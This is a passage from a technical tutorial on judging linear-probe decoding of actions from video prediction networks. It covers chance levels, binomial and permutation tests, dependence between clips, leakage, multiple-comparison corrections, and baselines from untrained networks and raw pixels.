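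Suppose an invented test set of 600 clips has 180 of hand waving and 84 of each of the other five actions. Guessing at random with equal odds for each action scores 16.7% on average, and guessing in proportion to each action's frequency scores 18.8%. Answering "waving" every time scores 30%, which is more than HPNet's bottom module achieved. An imbalance like this can arise by accident. A person takes longer to walk across the frame than to run across it, so cutting videos into fixed-length clips may produce more walking clips than running clips. Qiu and colleagues describe 16% as "essentially chance", which would be right if every action had the same number of clips, but they don't report how many clips each action had.

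Balanced accuracy removes the advantage of favouring a common label. It is the accuracy within each class, averaged over the classes:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{k=1}^{c}\frac{\text{clips of class } k \text{ labelled correctly}}{\text{clips of class } k}$$

The classifier that always predicts "waving" gets 100% on waving and 0% on the other five actions, so its balanced accuracy is 16.7%. Any classifier with no information about the true action has an expected balanced accuracy of $1/c$, where $c$ is the number of classes. It predicts label $k$ equally often whatever the true action is, so its expected accuracy within class $k$ is the share of its predictions that are $k$. These shares add up to 1, so their average over the $c$ classes is $1/c$.

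A probe's score can depend heavily on the measure used. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, trained probes to read a running count of open brackets from language models processing Python code. Most of the code had shallow nesting, and accuracy and balanced accuracy differed by as much as 55 percentage points. Balanced accuracy has a drawback, because it counts a rare class as much as a common one, so a handful of clips from a rare class can move the score.

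Researchers can also measure chance directly by training the probe on shuffled labels and testing it. This can reveal regularities that neither $1/c$ nor the most common class would show. In another of Jiang's tasks, the label at each position in a string of brackets was the nesting depth, which had eleven possible values, so $1/c$ was 9.1%. When Jiang gave each string the full series of depths from another string, the probes still scored about 24%. Some depths are much more common at certain positions, such as shallow ones near the start, so a probe that can decode position from the activity can predict the most common depth there. On a task with six classes, where position was less informative about the label, the same procedure produced about 17.7%, close to one sixth.

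The same thing could happen with long videos in which people always walk into view before they wave. A probe could then do better than $1/c$ just by detecting how much time had passed.

### The binomial test, with 600 clips

A guessing classifier will sometimes score well above chance, even when the chance level is correct. In *Exceeding chance level by chance*, Combrisson and Jerbi (2015) ran classifiers on 100 datasets of random noise, dividing each into arbitrary classes and varying the number of samples from 24 to 500. With small samples, accuracy could reach 70% for two classes and 50% for four. Changing the type of classifier or repeating the test with new splits of the data made little difference. They got similar results from real brain recordings made before the events that the classifiers were supposed to identify.

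The binomial test calculates how often guessing would do this well. If a classifier labels $n$ independent clips and has a probability of $1/c$ of being right on each, the probability that it gets at least $z$ of them right is:

$$P(X \ge z) = \sum_{i=z}^{n}\binom{n}{i}\left(\frac{1}{c}\right)^{i}\left(\frac{c-1}{c}\right)^{n-i}$$

Each term is the probability of getting exactly $i$ right, and the sum covers every result at least as good as the one observed. If the total is below some limit, usually 5%, researchers call the score statistically significant. Combrisson and Jerbi give thresholds for various sample sizes. With four classes, for example, accuracy must reach 32% to be significant at the 5% level on 100 samples, but only 28.2% on 500.

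For larger samples, the standard error gives a quick approximation. It is the typical distance between a guessing classifier's score and the chance level:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\frac{1}{c}\left(1-\frac{1}{c}\right)}{n}}$$

Qiu and colleagues do not say how many clips they scored, but they made their t-SNE plots from 600 test sequences, so 600 is a reasonable guess. If the six actions were equally common, the standard error at chance accuracy is $\sqrt{(1/6 \times 5/6)/600} = 0.0152$, or about 1.5 percentage points.

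A score of 19% is 2.3 percentage points above chance, or about 1.5 standard errors. That is 114 correct answers, where guessing would average 100. A guessing classifier would do at least that well about 7% of the time, so 19% just misses the usual limit. A score of 26% is about 6 standard errors above chance, and guessing would do that well less than once in a hundred million attempts. The top module's 63% is about 30 standard errors above chance.

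If Qiu and colleagues used most of the 600 sequences to train the classifier, the accuracy estimate would be much less precise. With 120 sequences left for testing, the standard error would be 3.4 percentage points, and 26% would be 2.7 standard errors above chance.

### Clips from the same video

The binomial formula assumes that each clip is an independent test, but clips from the same video are often nearly identical. Suppose a probe has learned nothing about actions and happens to label one clip of a man in a dark coat as "boxing". It will probably give the same label to the next clip from that video. If he is boxing, it gets both right, and otherwise it gets both wrong. This doesn't change the average score for guessing, but it makes very high and very low scores more common.

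The nine test people in KTH each performed six actions in four settings, which makes 216 videos. Qiu and colleagues cut 4,086 test sequences from them, about 19 per video. A sample of 600 sequences has nearly three per video. In the extreme case where a probe gets either all or none of a video's sequences right, the 600 sequences provide only 216 independent tests.

One person's waving may also look much the same in all four settings. If the probe is always either right in all four settings or wrong in all four, there are only 54 independent tests, one for each combination of person and action. The table shows how many standard errors each score lies above chance under these assumptions.

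| Independent unit | Number | Standard error | 19% | 26% | 63% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip | 600 | 1.5 points | 1.5 | 6.1 | 30 |
| Video | 216 | 2.5 points | 0.9 | 3.7 | 18 |
| Person and action | 54 | 5.1 points | 0.5 | 1.8 | 9 |

With 54 independent tests, a score of 26% means 14 correct answers, compared with an average of nine from guessing. A guessing classifier would do at least that well 5.6% of the time, so the bottom module's score would no longer be significant. The score of 63% would still be far higher than guessing could plausibly produce.

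The truth probably lies somewhere in between. If $n$ clips fall into groups of $m$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between being right on one clip and being right on another from the same group, the effective number of independent clips is:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

For 600 clips in 54 groups, the average group size $m$ is about 11. The clips are equivalent to 600 independent clips if the correlation within groups, $\rho$, is 0, about 149 if it is 0.3, and 54 if it is 1. At a correlation of 0.3, an accuracy of 26% is three standard errors above chance. Researchers who have the probe's answers for each clip can estimate $\rho$ directly, but it can't be estimated from the published averages.

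Dependence between clips also affects comparisons between layers. HPNet's accuracy rose from 57% in the third module to 63% in the fourth. If each score came from its own set of 600 independent clips, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.8 points, and the rise would be roughly two standard errors. With 54 independent tests, the standard error would be 9.4 points, which is larger than the rise. Both modules process the same clips, so a better test would use only the clips that one probe labels correctly and the other does not. The overall rise from 26% to 63% is too large to be explained by sampling error under any of these assumptions, but the rise from the third module to the fourth may not be.

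### Permutation tests

Researchers can create a guessing classifier by breaking the link between activity and labels, instead of calculating how one would behave. *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance* (Ojala and Garriga, 2010) describes this as a test of whether the classifier has found a real class structure in the data. For a probe of a video predictor, the test works as follows.

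1. Train the probe on the real labels and record its accuracy on the test clips.
2. Shuffle the labels, leaving the network's activity unchanged.
3. Train a new probe on the shuffled labels, repeating every choice that depended on the labels, such as the strength of the penalty on large weights. Score it against the shuffled test labels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times to get a distribution of scores.
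5. Count how many of the shuffled scores are at least as high as the real one. With $b$ such scores out of $N$ shuffles, the p-value is $(b+1)/(N+1)$.

If the real score is higher than all of 99 shuffled ones, for example, the p-value is $1/100$, or 0.01. Adding one to the top and bottom of the fraction counts the real labelling as one of the possible labellings and prevents a p-value of zero. Reaching a smaller p-value takes more shuffles, and each shuffle requires training a new probe. This is usually practical for a linear probe because the network's activity has to be computed only once.

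The shuffle has to preserve any dependence between clips. If researchers shuffle the labels clip by clip, three clips from one boxing video might become "walking", "waving" and "running". A probe that gives all three the same label can be right about one at most. The shuffled scores will cluster too tightly around 16.7%, and the real score will look more impressive than it should.

Shuffling whole videos solves this, because all the clips from one video receive the same new label. If a person's clips are also similar across settings, researchers can exchange the labels within each person. For example, all of one person's walking clips become "boxing", their boxing clips become "clapping", and so on through the six actions. Six labels can be reassigned in 720 ways, and researchers reassign each person's labels independently, so even nine people provide far more combinations than the test needs.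 This also keeps the number of actions per person the same as in the real data.

Permutation tests are particularly useful with cross-validation, where researchers divide the clips into several parts, or folds, and test the probe on each fold after training it on the others. Each clip serves once for testing and otherwise for training, so the errors in different folds are not independent, and the binomial test can produce p-values that are too small. In *Statistics for MVPA*, a set of teaching slides on decoding brain scans, Hebart recommends a binomial test without cross-validation and a permutation test with it.

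Combrisson and Jerbi compared the two methods on random noise, using 10,000 permutations, and found similar thresholds, with the permutation test slightly stricter for small samples. But their noise samples were independent, unlike clips from the same video.

### Near-duplicates in training and testing

Similar clips cause a more serious problem when they are split between the training and test sets, because they can then raise the score as well as make it less certain. This is a form of leakage, in which information about the test answers gets into training.

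Suppose researchers divide 600 KTH clips at random into ten folds, and three of the clips come from the same video. When one of those three is in the test fold, the chance that at least one of the other two is in the training set is 99%. The probe could score close to 100% by recognising coats and backgrounds, even if the layer contained nothing common to different people's boxing.

An ordinary permutation test would not catch this leak. Shuffling the labels clip by clip gives the near-copies different labels, so recognising the video no longer helps. The shuffled scores fall to about 17%, and the real score appears highly significant. Shuffling the labels by whole video keeps the near-copies' labels matched, so the probe can still transfer a label from one to another. The leak then raises the shuffled scores as well as the real one, which makes it detectable.

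Splitting by person prevents this leak in KTH, but near-copies can arise in other ways. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) trained probes on language models reading short stories about blame, many of which they had built from shared templates. They divided the stories into eight types and, for each type, tested a probe trained on the other seven. They also trained separate probes for the Chinese and English versions, so that no probe was tested on a translation of a story it had been trained on.

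Researchers can also leak information from the test clips before they train the probe, for example by rescaling each unit's activity using its average over all the clips. Jiang avoided this by calculating the averages from the training sequences only. This leak is usually much smaller than the one from near-duplicate clips, but preventing it takes no extra work.

### Testing ten modules and choosing the best

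Qiu and colleagues trained HPNet networks with one, two, three and four modules, so the decoding scores cover ten modules in total. If all ten were at chance and their scores were independent, the probability that at least one would pass a 5% test would be $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. Including the eight layers of PredNet and PredRNN++ would raise it to 60%.

The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the p-value limit by the number of tests, so each module needs a p-value of at most 0.005 instead of 0.05. The lowest passing score is about 21% assuming 600 independent clips, 24% assuming 216 and 33% assuming 54. HPNet's 26% passes under the first two assumptions but not the third. The upper three modules of the four-module network pass easily under all three.

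Holm's correction is less strict but gives the same protection. It compares the smallest p-value with $0.05/10$, the next smallest with $0.05/9$, and so on, stopping at the first that fails. A permutation test can also correct for testing several modules. For each shuffle, researchers train a probe on every module and keep only the highest score. They then compare each real score with the distribution of these highest scores. This method accounts for the fact that the modules' scores tend to rise and fall together because they all process the same clips.

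Picking the best layer has a similar effect on the reported accuracy. If ten probes all perform at chance and their scores are independent, the best score will average about 1.5 standard errors above chance. That is 19% on 600 independent clips and between 24% and 25% on 54. A researcher who tested ten layers and published only the best could therefore report a score like that of HPNet's bottom module even if all ten probes performed at chance. Qiu and colleagues published the scores for all four modules of their main network, so selection can't explain the pattern.

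To avoid this inflation, researchers can use a separate group of people to choose the layer, then score that layer once on the test group. The same applies to the time step, the type of unit and anything else they select by accuracy.

High scores do not always reliably identify the best layer. In Jiang's bracket task, two to four consecutive layers reached exactly 100%, and the layer ranked best changed with the random seed used for training. When Jiang needed a single layer, Jiang chose the shallowest one within half a point of the maximum.

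### What a pass or a fail establishes

A score near chance is weak evidence that a layer contains no information about the action. Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues (2021), in *Better-than-chance classification for signal detection*, found that accuracy can be less sensitive to a difference between two groups than a statistical test designed to detect one. Accuracy records only which label the probe chose for each clip. If the layer's activity differs slightly between walking and waving clips, but the difference moves few clips across the probe's boundary, the score barely changes.

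The number of clips also limits how small an effect a test can detect. To have an 80% chance of passing a single test at the 5% limit, a probe of six actions needs a true accuracy of about 20.5% with 600 independent clips and about 30% with 54. PredNet's scores of 16% to 19% are therefore compatible with a small amount of linearly decodable information about the actions.

With enough clips, however, a trivial effect can be statistically significant. If all 4,086 KTH test sequences were independent, the standard error would be 0.6 points, and a score of 18% would be significantly above chance even though the probe would be wrong more than four times out of five.

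These tests reject the hypothesis that the activity and the label are unrelated. A pass shows only that they are associated in some way. A probe given only the brightness of the pixels along the left and right edges might well pass too, because only some of the KTH actions take the person across the frame.

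## Comparison with untrained networks and raw pixels

A probe can often beat chance on a video predictor that has learned nothing. The frames show what the person is doing, and random weights rarely erase this. A score above chance may therefore reflect only what was already in the video. To find out what training contributed, researchers need the untrained baseline, which is the accuracy of the same probe on the same architecture with random weights. The evidence of learning in layer $l$ is the gap between the two scores:

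$$G_l = A_l^{\text{trained}} - A_l^{\text{untrained}}$$

Researchers can also train the probe directly on the pixels to see how much of the score it can reach without the network.

### What random weights do to a video

Any small grid of weights responds more strongly to some patterns than to others, for example to stripes of a certain width. Pooling then makes the response less sensitive to the pattern's exact position. *When CNNs Meet Random RNNs* (2020), citing earlier work by Saxe and colleagues, gives this combination as the likely reason random weights work well for recognising objects. In a video, a random filter that spans two frames may have a positive weight for one and a negative weight for the other, in which case it responds mainly to change and largely ignores a still background.

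A random layer can even make a label linearly decodable when it wasn't before. Take the four clips from the earlier example that no straight line could separate. Suppose the next layer has two units with arbitrary weights, $u_1 = \text{ReLU}(1.1h_1 - 0.9h_2)$ and $u_2 = \text{ReLU}(-0.8h_1 + h_2)$:

| Movement | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_1 + u_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
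| Walking | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Waving | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Waving | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |

A probe that adds the two units' outputs and sets a threshold of 0.6 now gets all four clips right. Most pairs of random units would do worse, but a layer with thousands of units has many chances to include a useful pair.

A recurrent network with random weights also preserves some information about movement. In a ConvLSTM, small random weights and zero biases leave every gate close to $\sigma(0) = 0.5$, so the memory is roughly $C_t \approx 0.5\,C_{t-1} + 0.5\,M_t$. Earlier frames stay in the memory but fade with each step. A hand moving to the right leaves a strong response at its current position and weaker responses to its left, and a probe could read the direction from that single state. After five more frames, about 3% of a frame's original contribution remains.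 If the forget gate's bias starts at 1, a common choice, the gate is about 0.73 and 21% remains. The untrained baseline therefore depends on the initial weights and biases, and researchers should initialize it the same way as the trained network.

Random networks can classify images well above chance. *Image classification and retrieval with random depthwise signed convolutional neural networks* (2018) cites accuracies of 53.2% and 74.8% from earlier work on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, where guessing scores 10%. It cautions that the earlier researchers may have trained more than the final layer. According to *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018), a random network could compete with trained ones at recognising objects if it had the right type of pooling, and average pooling worked better than max pooling.

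Training can also make a label harder to decode. Resnick, Zhan and Bruna (2019), in *Probing the State of the Art*, trained the same linear classifier on trained and random versions of four networks. ResNet-50 had learned from labelled photographs and AMDIM from unlabelled ones. The other two had learned from unlabelled video, CorrFlow by colouring frames and TimeCycle by following patches of the image through time and back. Their accuracies on CIFAR-10 were:

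| Network | Trained | Untrained | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 90.5% | 37.6% | 52.9 |
| AMDIM | 87.7% | 55.4% | 32.3 |
| CorrFlow | 59.7% | 52.0% | 7.7 |
| TimeCycle | 67.2% | 81.3% | −14.1 |

Training lowered TimeCycle's score to 67.2%, and Resnick and colleagues got the same result with several random seeds. Without the untrained baseline, that score would look like evidence that training on video teaches a network to distinguish object categories such as cats and lorries. They conclude that TimeCycle's training pushes it towards a representation in which these categories are hard to separate linearly. The trained network is still good at the tracking tasks it was designed for, so scoring below the baseline doesn't mean that it learned nothing.

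### What training added in PredNet

Lotter and colleagues included an untrained baseline when they introduced PredNet in 2016. They trained the network on 16,000 sequences of computer-generated faces, each turning at constant random speeds in both pan (shaking the head) and roll (tilting it towards a shoulder). Because the faces were synthetic, the researchers knew the exact value of everything they wanted to decode, including the starting angles, the two speeds and the numbers that defined each face's shape.

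"Deep Predictive Coding Networks for Video Prediction and Unsupervised Learning" fits a ridge regression, which is a linear regression with a penalty on large weights, to the recurrent units of different layers. It uses 4,000 sequences for training, 500 for validation and 1,000 for testing, then repeats the procedure on a PredNet with random weights. The random network was expected to beat chance, given earlier work on random weights. The trained networks generally did better still, and the difference was largest for pan speed.

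Lotter and colleagues do not explain why pan speed stood out. One possible reason is that roll only rotates the picture, while in a pan the nose moves further than the cheeks and one side of the face disappears. Pixel movement in a pan therefore depends on the shape of the face as well as the speed, and a random network may not separate the two.

The trained and untrained networks have the same architecture, so probes of a given module have the same number of inputs in both. Differences in size complicate comparisons between modules. With the published settings, PredNet's five modules have 4,096, 32,768, 16,384, 8,192 and 4,096 recurrent units, so a probe of the second module has eight times as many inputs as a probe of the first.

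The training loss affected decoding too. Networks trained with $L_{all}$, which also counts errors in the upper modules, allowed more accurate decoding of the first component of face shape than networks trained with the pixel-only loss $L_0$. The $L_0$ networks predicted frames slightly better, so better pixel prediction does not necessarily make every property of the scene easier to decode.

Lotter and colleagues then tested whether a linear SVM could recognise 25 new faces from still images, with each face shown in 56 orientations. They trained the SVM on 1 to 40 of these orientations and tested it on the rest, averaging over 50 random splits. Both versions of PredNet beat two autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input, and $L_{all}$ again beat $L_0$. This test compares learning to predict with learning to reproduce. Lotter and colleagues do not mention testing an untrained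 network here, so the results don't show how much of the accuracy came from training.

"Deep Predictive Coding Networks for Video Prediction and Unsupervised Learning" also decodes the steering angle of a car from a PredNet trained on about seven hours of mostly highway driving. The linear readout used the recurrent units of all layers, with the lower layers averaged down to the resolution of the top one. With 1,000 labelled examples, the readout from the $L_0$ model explained 74% of the variance in the angle. With 25,000, its mean squared error was 2.14 square degrees. A convolutional network trained directly on 396,000 labelled frames had an error of about 4, though it received only one frame at a time.

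$L_{all}$ did worse than $L_0$ on steering, the reverse of the face tests, but it still strongly outperformed random weights, so training clearly helped on this task too. However, the readout from $L_0$ was already reasonably accurate after a single frame. A still image of a bend in the road is a good clue to the steering angle, so some of the accuracy required no information about movement.

### Decoding during training

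Lotter and colleagues (2015) measured decoding accuracy repeatedly during training. Their predictive generative network passed frames through two convolutional layers into 1,024 LSTM units, then turned the LSTM's output into a predicted frame. It learned from 4,000 clips of faces turning about a vertical axis. After every five frames of input, a regression estimated the face's starting angle, speed and shape from the LSTM.

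With random weights, before training, the regression already reached an $r^2$ of about 0.83. Lotter and colleagues give this figure while discussing plots of rotation speed and the first component of face shape, but don't say which it refers to. After training, $r^2$ was 0.986 for speed and 0.877 for the face component. Training therefore cut the unexplained variance from about 17% to 1.4% if 0.83 refers to speed, but only to 12% if it refers to the face component.

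Decoding accuracy for speed and starting angle peaked quickly during training. Accuracy for face shape took longer, and for some shape components it fell at first while accuracy for speed and angle was rising. Someone who measured only early in training could therefore have concluded that training damaged the representation of faces.

A gap between trained and untrained networks also doesn't show that prediction caused the improvement. Lotter and colleagues trained the same architecture on the same clips as an autoencoder, to reproduce the last frame, which was part of its input. Decoding from the autoencoder gave an $r^2$ of 0.927 for speed and 0.834 for the first face component. The predictor's $r^2$ values were higher by 0.059 and 0.043, respectively. These differences are a better estimate of the benefit of prediction than the predictor's advantage over random weights.

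Training can also change a layer's activity more than the decoding score suggests. In the 2015 network, training moved the activity for clips with different speeds and face shapes further apart along the directions the regression used, although the overall size of the activity did not increase. A regression can pick out a weak signal in a random network by giving it a large weight, so its accuracy may improve only a little when that signal becomes stronger.

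A measure without fitted weights can show a much larger difference between trained and untrained networks. *Unsupervised predictive coding models may explain visual brain representation* (Fonseca, 2019) compared PredNet with brain scans of people looking at photographs. The score measured whether pairs of photographs that produced different activity in the network also produced different activity in the brain. For early visual cortex, the score was 5.25% with random weights and 39.90% after training on an hour of driving video, where 100% is the best score possible given the noise in the scans.

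### Action recognition with newer predictors

Gütlin, Auksztulewicz and Doerig (2026), in *Local learning is all you need*, compared PredNet with their own Predictive Brain Networks (PBNs) on action recognition. A PBN is a stack of recurrent autoencoders in which each level predicts its next input. Most versions are trained to make each prediction more similar to the true next input than to other inputs. The researchers trained PredNet and the PBNs on the same natural videos and matched their numbers of weights to within 3%. They also tested an untrained PBN and two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt, trained on labelled photographs.

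Gütlin and colleagues took activity from the deepest encoder layer of each network, or the corresponding recurrent layer of PredNet, and joined the time steps. They then used a linear classifier and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each test clip the label of the most similar training clip. The table lists the models in the paper's order and groups the two image classifiers and the three main trained PBNs, which differ in how training signals pass between levels.

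| Network | UCF-101, nearest neighbour | UCF-101, linear | Moments in Time, nearest neighbour | Moments in Time, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | 88.1–92.1% | 33.7–46.4% | 3.4–5.9% | 6.4–10.2% |
| PredNet | 77.3% | 7.1% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Untrained PBN | 63.4% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Main trained PBNs | 81.9–84.9% | 27.0–30.9% | 1.6–2.1% | 3.8–4.4% |
| Guessing | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

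The matched comparison is between trained and untrained PBNs. On UCF-101, which has 101 actions, training raised linear probe accuracy from 3.9% to between 27.0% and 30.9%. On Moments in Time, which has 339 actions, it raised accuracy from chance to about 4%. This is good evidence that these networks learned something that makes actions easier to decode.

PredNet's 7.1% is harder to interpret because there is no score for an untrained PredNet. It is 3.2 points above the untrained PBN's score, but the two networks have different architectures, and an untrained PredNet might score anywhere from 1% to more than 7%. On Moments in Time, PredNet's linear score was at chance. Its similarity to brain scans was also no better than the untrained PBN's in any of seven visual areas, whereas Fonseca found a large gain from training. The two studies used different images, measures and versions of PredNet,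 and only Fonseca compared it with an untrained PredNet.

A fourth trained PBN, which subtracts the prediction from the input and passes the result upward, scored 33.8% with nearest neighbour and 2.6% with the linear classifier. Both scores are lower than the untrained PBN's, so training made the labels harder to recover, as it did with TimeCycle.

The nearest-neighbour scores on UCF-101 are suspiciously high, with 63% accuracy across 101 actions even for a network with random weights. UCF-101's 13,320 clips come in groups of four to seven from the same source video or a very similar one, with the same person and background. Gütlin and colleagues divided the clips into five folds for cross-validation but don't say whether they kept each group in one fold. If they divided the clips at random, a test clip from a group of five would have a 99.8% chance ($1 - 0.2^4$) of having at least one other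 clip from its group in the training folds. The classifier could then label the test clip correctly by matching the person and background, without recognising the action.

The untrained network's nearest-neighbour accuracy on Moments in Time was only 0.6%, which gives some support to this explanation. But the actions in that dataset are also much harder to recognise, and even the image classifiers reached only 3.4% and 5.9%. Repeating the UCF-101 test with each group confined to one fold would settle the question.

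Subtracting the untrained network's score doesn't remove such a leak. Training could make a network better at matching clips from the same video, which would widen the gap between the trained and untrained scores even if the network learned nothing about actions in general. This could partly explain PredNet's 14-point lead over the untrained PBN in the nearest-neighbour test.

Two earlier papers on action recognition used action labels to train PredNet, so their scores don't show what it would learn from predicting video alone. *Predictive Coding Networks Meet Action Recognition* reported 82.7% on UCF-101 in 2019, but its PredNet received features from a ResNet-50 already trained to name actions. On HMDB51, a set of 51 actions, ResNet-50 alone scored 55.0%, and adding PredNet raised this to 58.4%. In 2020 Rane and colleagues trained an extended PredNet to predict frames and name 174 detailed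 actions at the same time. It scored 28.2%, while the best published system scored 51.4%.

### Why accuracy can rise with depth without learning

HPNet's decoding accuracy rose from 26% in the bottom module to 63% at the top. The paper's main text gives no decoding scores for an untrained HPNet, so it is unclear how much of this rise came from learning. Layer size, pooling and receptive field width all change with depth, and each could raise accuracy even with random weights.

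Qiu and colleagues used 64 by 64 pixel frames and gave the four modules 24, 48, 96 and 192 channels on KTH. If pooling halves the width and height between modules, each module has a quarter as many locations as the one below and twice as many channels, so it has half as many values. The last column of the table shows how this could affect a probe, using a simple model explained below.

| Module | Locations | Channels | Values per frame | Width of a unit's patch | Accuracy in the model |
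|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 × 64 | 24 | 98,304 | 3 pixels | 61% |
| 2 | 32 × 32 | 48 | 49,152 | 8 pixels | 65% |
| 3 | 16 × 16 | 96 | 24,576 | 18 pixels | 70% |
| 4 | 8 × 8 | 192 | 12,288 | 38 pixels | 77% |

With far more values than clips, a probe can fit accidental differences between the training clips. This is overfitting, and it tends to be worse in larger layers. Suppose a probe has to distinguish two equally common actions in a layer with $d$ units. Each unit has independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the average activity for one action is a distance of $2s$ from the average for the other. The probe estimates both averages from $N$ training clips and uses the difference as its weights. Its accuracy on new clips is approximately:

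$$\text{accuracy} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{s^2}{\sqrt{s^2 + d/N}}\right)$$

$\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than $z$. The term $d/N$ represents the errors in the weights, which add up over all the units. With unlimited training clips, this term disappears, and for $s = 2$ the accuracy is 98% for a layer of any size. With 480 clips, accuracy is 61% for a layer the size of HPNet's bottom module and 77% for one the size of its top module. The two actions are equally far apart in both layers, so the higher accuracy comes entirely from having fewer units.

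The effect would probably be smaller in HPNet. Neighbouring units usually have similar activity, so the 98,304 units contain far fewer independent sources of noise than units. A well-chosen penalty on large weights would also reduce the effect.

If researchers averaged each map into one number instead of flattening it, the four layers would have 24, 48, 96 and 192 values, from bottom to top. The bottom layer might then score badly because averaging had left the probe with too little information. Flattening can also favour the top layer, but for the opposite reason.

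Pooling separately helps the probe handle small differences in where people stand from clip to clip. Moving a hand five pixels to the left changes which locations respond in module 1, so a weight learned from one person may be in the wrong place for another. In module 4, each location covers an eight-by-eight-pixel square, and the hand will often stay in the same square. *Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights* (2015) cites work showing that a classifier needs considerably fewer examples when its inputs don't change as an object moves or changes size. Pooling provides some of this tolerance even in a random network.

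A unit's receptive field, the patch of the image that can affect it, widens with depth even in a random network. A linear probe can't compute a combination such as "the arm is moving and the legs are still" unless an earlier layer has already computed it. With a wider receptive field, a single unit can cover both the arm and the legs, and each additional ReLU can form such combinations by chance.

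Receptive fields affect trained networks as well. Rane and colleagues found that PredNet's predictions improved only when the receptive fields of its topmost layers covered the whole frame. They increased this coverage by adding layers, enlarging the filters or shrinking the image. A difference between two layers or two models may therefore reflect how much of the image each unit covers.

An untrained network's accuracy may instead fall with depth, because random layers lose information and the losses accumulate. *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014) tested a deep image classifier with random weights in its lower layers. Performance fell quickly when the first one or two layers were random and dropped to near chance with three or more. If an untrained HPNet behaved like this, the gap between trained and untrained scores would grow with depth faster than the trained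 scores do.

Decoding can also miss changes between layers. O'Reilly, Russin and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Predictive Learning in Neocortex and Pulvinar*, measured which objects produced similar activity in each layer of a network instead of training a decoder. In preliminary work on their own brain-inspired model, they had found decoding "not a very sensitive measure" of how representations differed between layers. They also trained a six-layer PredNet on short films of 156 moving objects. Its first layer differed from the other five, but representations did not change progressively from the second layer to the sixth, so stacking layers and training them on prediction does not automatically make representations increasingly abstract.

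### Separating learning from architecture

The most direct remedy is to plot the untrained network's score at every layer beside the trained network's. The table shows HPNet's actual scores with two invented sets of scores for an untrained network.

| Scores | Module 1 | Module 2 | Module 3 | Module 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPNet, trained | 26% | 41% | 57% | 63% |
| Untrained, example A | 17% | 17% | 17% | 17% |
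| Gap in points, example A | 9 | 24 | 40 | 46 |
| Untrained, example B | 24% | 38% | 52% | 57% |
| Gap in points, example B | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

In example A, the untrained network stays at chance, so the 37-point rise depends entirely on learning. In example B, the untrained scores rise by 33 points, so training accounts for only 4 of the 37 points. HPNet's published scores are compatible with both examples. Researchers should repeat the untrained test with several sets of random weights, because one set may be unusually good or bad. They should also choose the strength of the probe's penalty separately for each network.

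Qiu and colleagues decoded actions while HPNet was probably running on its own predicted frames (dead reckoning), which makes this comparison more difficult. An untrained HPNet can't predict a recognisable person, so its scores would soon fall to chance simply because its input had become meaningless. For a fair comparison, researchers could decode while both networks receive real frames, or feed the trained network's predicted frames to the untrained one.

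Researchers can also give every layer the same number of dimensions. They might use principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which activity varies most, and keep the first 200 from each layer, calculated from the training clips only. PCA can discard information about a label that accounts for little of the variation, so a useful check is a random projection, which replaces the activity with 200 randomly weighted sums and roughly preserves the distances between clips. Averaging every module's maps down to the same 8 by 8 grid would equalise the spatial detail, but HPNet's modules would still have between 1,536 and 12,288 values each because their channel counts differ.

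Researchers can also test whether overfitting causes the differences between layers by adding training clips. In the model above, quadrupling the clips from 480 to 1,920 raises accuracy from 61% to 70% in the largest layer and from 77% to 89% in the smallest. With 100 times as many clips, both exceed 90% and the difference almost disappears. If the differences between real layers shrink in the same way, overfitting is a likely cause.

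Comparing a probe on the network's representations with one on the raw input shows whether the network made the label easier to decode. Bütepage, Black and colleagues (2017) included this baseline in *Deep representation learning for human motion prediction and classification*, which tested networks that predict motion-capture data, the recorded positions of a person's joints. They classified nine actions, including walking, boxing and eating, from 1.6 seconds of movement. Their classifier was a two-layer network, so its accuracy doesn't measure linear decodability.

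| Input to the classifier | Values | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Raw joint positions | 7,200 | 76% |
| First 75 principal components | 75 | 73% |
| Lower layer of the predictor | 300 | 78% |
| Middle layer | 100 | 74% |
| Upper layer | 300 | 67% |

The scores are for the simplest of the three predictors that Bütepage and colleagues tested. Its best layer beat the raw data by only two percentage points, and accuracy fell towards the output. The 78% accuracy is well above chance, but because the raw data did almost as well, it is mainly evidence that the network compressed 7,200 values into 300 without losing information about the action. However, the raw data were joint positions, which are already a convenient description of movement. A network that starts from pixels has more room to improve on its input.

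For KTH, the pixel probe should receive the same frames as the network. HPNet's bottom features are only a linear filter of those pixels, so any large difference in accuracy between the pixel probe and a linear probe of the bottom module would probably come from overfitting or the penalty on large weights.

Frame differences are a stronger baseline. Researchers subtract each frame from the next, take the absolute value at every pixel and average the results over the clip:

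$$D_i = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\left|x_{t,i}-x_{t-1,i}\right|$$

Here $x_{t,i}$ is the brightness of pixel $i$ in frame $t$, and $T$ is the number of frames. The absolute value matters because a linear probe can subtract frames but can't remove the sign of the difference. The resulting map shows where things moved. Waving leaves a bright area beside the head and shoulders, boxing leaves one in front of the chest, and running leaves a band across the frame. Averaged down to an 8 by 8 grid, the map has 64 values, compared with 12,288 in HPNet's top module. If a linear probe on those 64 values also scored around 63%, the top module's score would not be evidence that HPNet had learned to represent actions.

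## Controlled stimuli: telling movement apart from appearance

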